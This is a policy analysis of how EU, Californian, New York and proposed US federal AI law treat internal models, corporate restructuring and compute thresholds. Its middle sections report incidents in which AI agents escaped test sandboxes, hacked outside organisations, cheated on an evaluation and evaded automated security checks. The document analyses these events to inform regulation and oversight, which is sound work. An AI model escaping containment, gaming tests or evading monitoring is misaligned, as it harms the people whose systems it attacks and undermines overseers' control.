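A developer might also argue that all its internal work is research. Article 2(6) exempts only systems and models made solely for scientific research, and Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product-oriented research can run at full production scale. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception develops would count as scientific research, but using a powerful one to speed up the training of the next product would not.

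The analogy has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN is enormous, but its work is plainly scientific. A test based on purpose is also imprecise, because research results can end up in products. Under the GDPR's recitals, scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work, which a developer could cite in its favour.

Exemptions of this kind have attracted commercial users before. Yew and colleagues mention that Japan used a scientific exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. An AI developer has a much better claim to be doing research than a whaling fleet does, so the AI Act's exemption will be harder to police.

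### The Hugging Face incident

These questions became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack computer systems, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were largely trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers elsewhere, and no human directed the attack.

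The main driver of the incident was a research model that OpenAI had built only for internal use. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played a smaller part. Andrš quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that the internal model "had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customer data or products. An OpenAI team had noticed models reaching the internet in late May, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff let the evaluation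 continue.

OpenAI then locked away the internal model, paused some training of new models and tightened its security. It also compared its internal tests with the products it sells. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's normal instructions and software controls cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, but it had not run such monitoring on these tests.

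Some of that difference was deliberate, because a test of a model's maximum hacking ability is less informative if the model refuses to hack. But monitoring and isolation don't create that problem, and OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models of this capability use tools. Before July, a model that OpenAI sold to customers had more protection around it than a comparable or stronger model that it tested in-house.

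### Did the Act cover the incident?

Lawyers disagree about whether the incident had to be reported. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably fell outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) excludes testing before release and the duty to report serious incidents concerns models on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol strengthens the case for reporting, since OpenAI can't describe its commercial model as purely internal. That argument would not apply if the research model had acted alone.

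The broad reading doesn't help much with the research model either, because it covers a model once staff put it to work, and OpenAI has described this one only in training and evaluation. The exception for testing in real-world conditions also fits poorly. The Act defines such testing as a way to gather data on a system's intended use, whereas the agents reached the real world by escaping accidentally.

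A company's duties may also depend on whether it plans to sell a model. The provider of a systemic-risk model on the market has to assess risks across the model's whole life, including its development. If a company runs a dangerous test on a model, it must include that test in its assessment if it later sells the model in Europe, but it may have no such duty if it never sells the model.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the second model in the incident as "pre-release". A week later, it said the model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. Nothing public suggests that legal advice prompted the new description, which may simply be more accurate. But outsiders had no way to check what OpenAI had planned for the model.

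### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before it had any power to fine them. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its Claude models reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reported the talks in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. By late August, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

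In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the two incidents, because it had found that the documents they supplied voluntarily were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions include whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. On 9 October the Commission also convened its scientific panel to discuss loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves.

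Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the legal dispute. People familiar with the plans think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Legal experts questioned this in October, pointing out that both incidents happened during tests.

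It may be safer for the Commission to investigate the companies' released models. Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to secure both the model and the infrastructure it runs on. If the agents that gained administrator access inside OpenAI could have reached systems that hold its commercial models, the Commission could investigate the security of those models without deciding whether the research prototype was on the market. The companies' replies might answer the technical question of whether the agents could have reached those systems.

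An investigation based only on released models would leave the status of internal models unsettled. If one were based on the prototype itself, the EU Court of Justice could end up deciding between the two readings, though probably not for years.

### Safety reasons and legal reasons for withholding a model

A company can have a good safety reason to keep a model in-house. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful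 models.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. The Hugging Face incident supports Anthropic's point about internal models. Withholding a model stops customers from misusing it, but the research model caused damage before any customer could use it. Pistillo also cites concerns that AI systems that help train their successors could make progress too fast for people to understand or control.

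The staff's reported worries are about controlling the models, and there is no public evidence that either company has kept a model in-house to avoid the AI Act. Withholding a model that its own developers can't control also counts as ordinary business under the introduction's test, because the developers would have reason to withhold it under any law.

The financial incentive to keep a model in-house depends on how much of its value comes from sales. Suppose a model could earn €400 million a year from European customers and complying with the Act would cost €20 million. The developer would not give up €400 million to save €20 million. Now suppose the model's main use is to speed up the developer's own research, and customers would be nearly as happy with a weaker version. Keeping the stronger model in-house might cost the developer only €10 million a year in lost sales, so it would be worth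 doing to save €20 million. As AI does more of the work of AI research, more models are likely to resemble the second one.

On the narrow reading, a developer that withholds a model from sale purely because it judges the model too dangerous has fewer duties under the Act than one that sells a safer model. Most other forms of restructuring in this field change which firm has a duty, but keeping a model inside the company can leave nobody with it, even though the same engineers continue to run the same model on the same computers.

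### California's rule on internal use

As Pistillo notes, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. This duty applies whether or not they release the models. They must also publish a safety framework that explains how they do this, including how they handle a model that gets around their oversight.

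They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so state officials may know about a danger that the public doesn't. Developers make the assessments themselves, and the law sets no level of risk at which they must stop using the model.

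SB 53 would therefore give the state some information about a model like OpenAI's prototype even if no customer ever used it. But the law concerns catastrophic risk, and a developer could conclude in good faith that an early prototype poses none. OpenAI's managers didn't grasp the significance of what their agents were doing in May and June, so a quarterly summary written then might have left out that activity.

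### What outsiders can learn

Anyone with an account can test a released model and publish the results. For information about an internal model, outsiders mostly depend on the developer or on someone it has harmed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models. By contrast, the public learned only in August that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission in May.

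Fortune (2026) reported that three days after OpenAI's first announcement, outsiders still didn't know exactly which models had taken part, how they had worked together or how the company's controls had failed. OpenAI later answered many of these questions in a report and let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour. The groups found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans. OpenAI revealed far more than most companies do after a security failure, but the outside investigation depended on its invitation.

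Authorities have several ways to find out more:

- **Information requests.** Since August, the AI Office can compel answers from providers instead of relying on informal contact, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. A company could still object that a purely internal model is outside the Act.
- **Reports on released models.** OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Signatories have to give the AI Office an outline of how they plan to develop a released model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. The office could learn indirectly that a stronger internal model exists.
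- **Subpoenas.** Alabama's attorney general has sent one to OpenAI, and 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. These powers don't depend on whether it placed a model on the European market.
- **Employees.** The Commission has a tool through which people who work with AI providers can report suspected breaches. Employees may be the only outside source on an incident that harms nobody beyond the company.

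Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to go further and make companies publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Full publication could reveal trade secrets and new attack methods, so confidential disclosure to an authority is probably a better default.

Küsters suggests aviation as a model because its independent accident investigators examine test flights as well as certified operations. He wants the Commission to clarify, through the code of practice or other guidance, how companies should report serious incidents that happen before release. A company would then have to report an escape like the one in May whether or not it planned to sell the model. But guidance can't extend the Act, so if the courts adopt the narrow reading, a binding duty to report incidents with purely internal models would need new legislation.

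## US frontier AI laws: thresholds, affiliates and proposals to regulate the company

California's duty to assess the risks of in-house models applies only to developers that earn enough revenue and have trained a large enough model. New York has copied both tests in a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Each state combines the revenue of companies under common control, so a rich group can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary. Neither state combines the revenue of companies linked only by contract.

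### SB 1047's rule on corporate structure

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them, hire independent auditors and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have let the state sue a developer for damages and seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation that harmed people or property.

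That much liability gives a group a reason to train its models in a company that can't pay, which is the judgment-proof problem again. The bill therefore required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if two conditions were met. First, the companies had taken steps, when setting up their structure, to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability". Second, the structure obstructed efforts to collect penalties or damages, or to enforce a court order.

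Suppose a software group gives a subsidiary $10 million and has it train a model with $200 million of computing that the group pays for. The subsidiary breaks the law and the model causes $1 billion of damage. The penalty alone could reach $20 million, twice what the subsidiary owns. Under ordinary company law, the group would probably not have to pay. Under SB 1047, it would have had to pay if the attorney general proved that it had chosen the structure to avoid liability. The group could have defended itself by showing that it had another reason for using the subsidiary, or by insuring the subsidiary well enough to cover the claims.

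The bill also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability for violations to its customers in exchange for access to its products. A separate definition treated a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person, so two companies that trained a model together could have counted as a single developer.

### What SB 53 requires, and of whom

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has no clause on corporate structure. It has less need of one, because it doesn't make developers liable for what others do with their models, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) uses three definitions to decide who has which duties:

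- A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model, or has started to, using that much computing.
- A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries.

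The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a company trains a model with 7×10^25 operations, uses 2×10^25 more for reinforcement learning and later uses another 2×10^25 for an update, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the model exceeds the threshold. The EU's guidelines are much less clear about whether successive modifications add up.

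| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a short report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes, with summaries of its risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
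| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The act requires a smaller developer to report a serious incident but sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. The developer's employees can still sue if it punishes them for reporting a danger.

### Four firms under SB 53

The four hypothetical firms below offer similar products. Each of the two labs has trained its own model with 2×10^26 operations.

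| Firm | Has it trained a frontier model? | Revenue that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab with $20 million of revenue, wholly owned by a software group with $30 billion | Yes | About $30 billion | Large frontier developer, with all the duties |
| An independent lab with $20 million of revenue | Yes | $20 million | Frontier developer, with the lighter duties |
| A software company with $30 billion of revenue that sells the independent lab's model under contract | No | Irrelevant | No duties |
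| A company with $30 billion of revenue that fine-tunes an open-weight model, using 10^24 operations | Probably not | Irrelevant | Probably no duties |

The affiliate test works as intended for a lab with a rich parent, because the group's revenue would count toward the threshold even if it put three holding companies between itself and the lab.

Now suppose the group sells the lab to outside investors and signs a contract to keep selling the lab's model. Sales of the model bring in $2 billion a year. The software company keeps 80% and pays the lab the other $400 million, which raises the lab's revenue to $420 million. The lab is below the threshold and the software company hasn't trained a model, so neither has to publish a safety framework, even though the same engineers still supply the same model to the same customers. The lab would become a large frontier developer only if its share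 of sales rose above 24%.

SB 53 doesn't define control, so the attorney general could argue that a contract amounts to control if it lets the seller direct the lab's decisions, though an ordinary sales contract would not. The missing definition also makes it unclear how SB 53 treats minority investors, such as one with 40% of a lab's shares and a few seats on its board.

A company would have little reason to give up a valuable lab just to avoid publishing a framework and risking $1 million fines. A lab is more likely to stay under the revenue threshold without intending to, because labs raise money from investors and sell through larger partners for ordinary business reasons, and investment doesn't count as revenue. A lab could raise $5 billion, spend it all on training and still have only the lighter duties. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a lab with a very successful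 launch in January could also keep those duties until the following January.

Whether the company fine-tuning the open-weight model counts as a frontier developer depends on how one reads the definitions. A frontier developer must itself have used enough computing to meet the test, which suggests that the original developer's training run doesn't count toward the fine-tuner's total. But the rule for adding up compute includes "the original training run" without specifying whose. If that run counted, a small business could become a frontier developer by making one material change to a model it had downloaded. A court would probably reject that reading, because it contradicts the legislature's stated wish to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. SB 1047 avoided this ambiguity by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25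 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become a developer.

SB 53 also leaves a gap within corporate groups, because it adds up affiliates' revenue but doesn't mention adding up their computing. If one subsidiary trained a model with 8×10^25 operations and its sister company added 4×10^25, the model would exceed the threshold, but each company could claim that it hadn't used enough computing to be a frontier developer. A court might well reject that claim, but SB 53 gives it no express rule for doing so.

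### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does contain such a rule. The New York State Senate's final text of the Act defines a person to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert", the wording SB 1047 used. The two sister companies could therefore count as one developer. The state could try the same argument against an independent lab and its seller, but it would be much weaker unless the seller had helped train the model.

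New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after reaching a deal with legislators to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would have placed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced most of the original with California's definitions, including the 10^26 test and the $500 million revenue test, which counts affiliates' revenue.

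Some differences remain. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, not 15 days, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules to implement the law.

The final law has no general rule against evasion. An earlier print of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, had three provisions that would have made restructuring harder:

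- It repeated SB 1047's clause on corporate formalities almost word for word.
- If a developer transferred all its rights in a model to another company, the duties went with them.
- It covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 limited this to distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing.

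The loss of the distillation rule may matter most for safety. A company can distil a model trained with 3×10^26 operations into one that needs far less computing but keeps much of the larger model's ability. Under the final law, the smaller model is a frontier model only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. The law doesn't specify whether the computing that produced the larger model's outputs counts toward that total.

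The amendments also added a sentence that lets a large developer argue that someone else may be responsible for a harm. The developer still has its own duties, but this is a big change from the earlier print of New York's bill, which would have voided contracts that shifted liability to customers.

New York will at least have more information about who owns the labs. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the past five years. A developer that trades on a stock exchange, or whose ultimate parent does, must name only owners of 50% or more. The developer must file again whenever a model changes hands, which should make a spin-off visible to the state. The filings won't reveal an independent lab's sales contracts, because the disclosure duty applies only to large developers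 and covers only ownership.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could replace both state laws, and the Trump administration wants a single national standard. On 11 December 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct such a standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Such an order doesn't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

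By August 2026, three states had laws requiring frontier safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI was still urging Congress to pass a federal framework, so the state laws remained in place. ARI also reported that the administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria, so developers face unpublished federal rules about release in addition to the states' published transparency rules.

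Both state laws let the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### What a compute threshold misses

The 10^26 test can miss very capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give OpenAI's small reasoning models as examples in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that did better on hard problems when it had more time to think. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold, which was also 10^26 operations. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding.

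A model trained with less compute than the threshold is not a frontier model under California's or New York's definition, even if its developer has trained other models above the threshold. The release report, incident reports and safety framework all concern frontier models. A developer could therefore train a model with 6×10^25 operations, advance the state of the art, and release it without California requiring any of these for that model. The same model would be well above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

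CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* makes the best case for compute thresholds. Training compute correlates strongly with what a given type of model can do, it is fairly easy to measure, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. But CSET cautions against relying on compute alone. Reasoning models weaken the case because what they can do also depends on how much compute they use to answer a question. Outsiders also don't know whether training the full-size o1 took more than 10^26 operations, so a regulator would need the developer's own records to check.

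A lower threshold would cover more of these small but capable models, but it would also cover ordinary ones, and more of them each year as computing gets cheaper. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annually whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered.

### The case for regulating the company

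A law could instead apply to a company based on the company's characteristics, and then cover everything it does with advanced AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Dean Ball co-wrote the proposal before he joined the White House's science office and, later, OpenAI.

They argue that training compute was becoming harder to define as well as less informative. They ask whether a developer should count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or a failed run that it restarts from an earlier point. Each state could answer differently, and developers would have reason to prefer answers that kept their models below the threshold. Caputo (2025) had similar doubts about rules that rely on pretraining.

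A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would have a worse flaw. If a law applied only once a developer found that its model could help build a weapon, the developer would have a reason not to test for that ability.

Their strongest argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent and another, much weaker, that knows unpublished facts about biological weapons. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but the agent could use the other model's knowledge. A rule that only required testing each model separately would miss this risk.

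Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A regulator can approve a drug once because the pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but a bank's bad decision can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They suggest that developers report at regular intervals on new capabilities in any model they are training, storing or using, and report major decisions in between. Nobody would then have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, the problem that made the EU's rules on modification complicated.

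SB 53 and the RAISE Act already regulate the company in part. Their revenue test counts the whole group's revenue, as the minimum tax on multinationals does, and the framework they require must cover internal governance and security. But either law applies to a company only once it has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold, and the company's main duties don't extend to its other models.

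### Spin-offs, joint ventures and open weights

A company-based law gives companies a reason to restructure. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a developer might spread its research spending over several companies to keep each one below $1 billion, but they note that US courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one in labour, banking and bankruptcy law. They also argue that an attempt in bad faith would be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier.

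That is convincing for subsidiaries, but less so for companies with separate owners, as the history of rented bank charters suggests. Ball's more specific draft federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), would require a safety framework from any developer that, with its affiliates, has spent at least $1 billion on frontier research over the previous 36 months. Owning 25% of a company's votes would count as control.

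| Restructuring | Result under Ball's draft |
|---|---|
| A group spins off a lab that spends $1.2 billion a year | The lab is covered on its own |
| The group splits the lab into two independent firms that spend $600 million a year each | Both are covered within two years |
| Four companies each own 25% of a joint venture that spends $300 million a year | The venture is covered if the affiliates' combined spending reaches $1 billion |
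| Five companies each own 20% of the same venture | The venture is probably not covered, unless one of them has a controlling influence |
| A rich company sells an independent lab's finished model | The seller is not covered, but the lab is if it spends enough |
| A company spends $5 million fine-tuning an open-weight model | The company is not covered, unless it also spends heavily on frontier research |

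A spending test handles spin-offs better than SB 53's revenue test does, because whichever company does the research has to spend money on it. It would also cover the independent lab that had raised $5 billion but sold almost nothing. The draft's definition of a developer includes a company that sets the goals of training and directs someone else to do it, and payments to contractors count as research spending. A software company that commissions a model would therefore find it hard to avoid the draft's requirements by having a separate lab train it.

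The joint venture with five owners shows that companies can avoid any fixed ownership percentage by keeping each stake below it. Adding New York's "acting in concert" wording would help, because it depends on what the owners do together rather than the size of each stake.

Open weights are the biggest gap, because a law that covers only big spenders can't do much about a small firm that removes a downloaded model's safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the largest companies. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty. California's legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

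### Objections to company-based rules

Supporters of model-based rules can fairly object that spending is no better than compute as a measure of danger. If algorithms keep improving, a lab might build a dangerous model for $200 million and stay outside a company-based law. Compute thresholds share this serious weakness. Applied to the leading labs, however, a spending test has one advantage over a compute threshold, because it counts the researchers and experiments behind a better algorithm even when the final training run is small.

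Others would regulate uses of AI instead. In opposing SB 1047, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, because a developer can't foresee or block every misuse (CalChamber, 2024). R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* objects that an earlier version of the RAISE Act would have held developers responsible for applications that other firms built. Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that governments can feasibly regulate how people use AI within their own countries, but will find it much harder to control development at the global frontier, partly because they can't verify compliance.

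These objections are good reasons not to make a developer pay for every misuse of its model, but they are weaker reasons to reject duties to test, secure and report. A customer usually can't tell whether a model learned during training to deceive people, and a model that stays in-house has no outside customer to regulate. Rules on use can also burden far more firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 2025 Texas bill under which a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

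A law that combined the two tests would cover more of these cases than either test alone. It could apply to any company that spends $1 billion on frontier research or has trained one model above a compute threshold, and then cover all of that company's advanced models. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention this kind of design as a possibility. It would cover a big spender's models below the compute threshold, as well as a lab that spends less but trains one very large model. A wealthy seller would remain outside unless the law also gave sellers duties, such as passing on reports of serious incidents.

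No existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow a framework that it writes itself and can weaken if it publishes a justification within 30 days. Lawfare reported that in 2026 the executive branch was considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers. Such a body could set common standards, but it would need a definition of "frontier developer" that companies couldn't easily avoid by restructuring.
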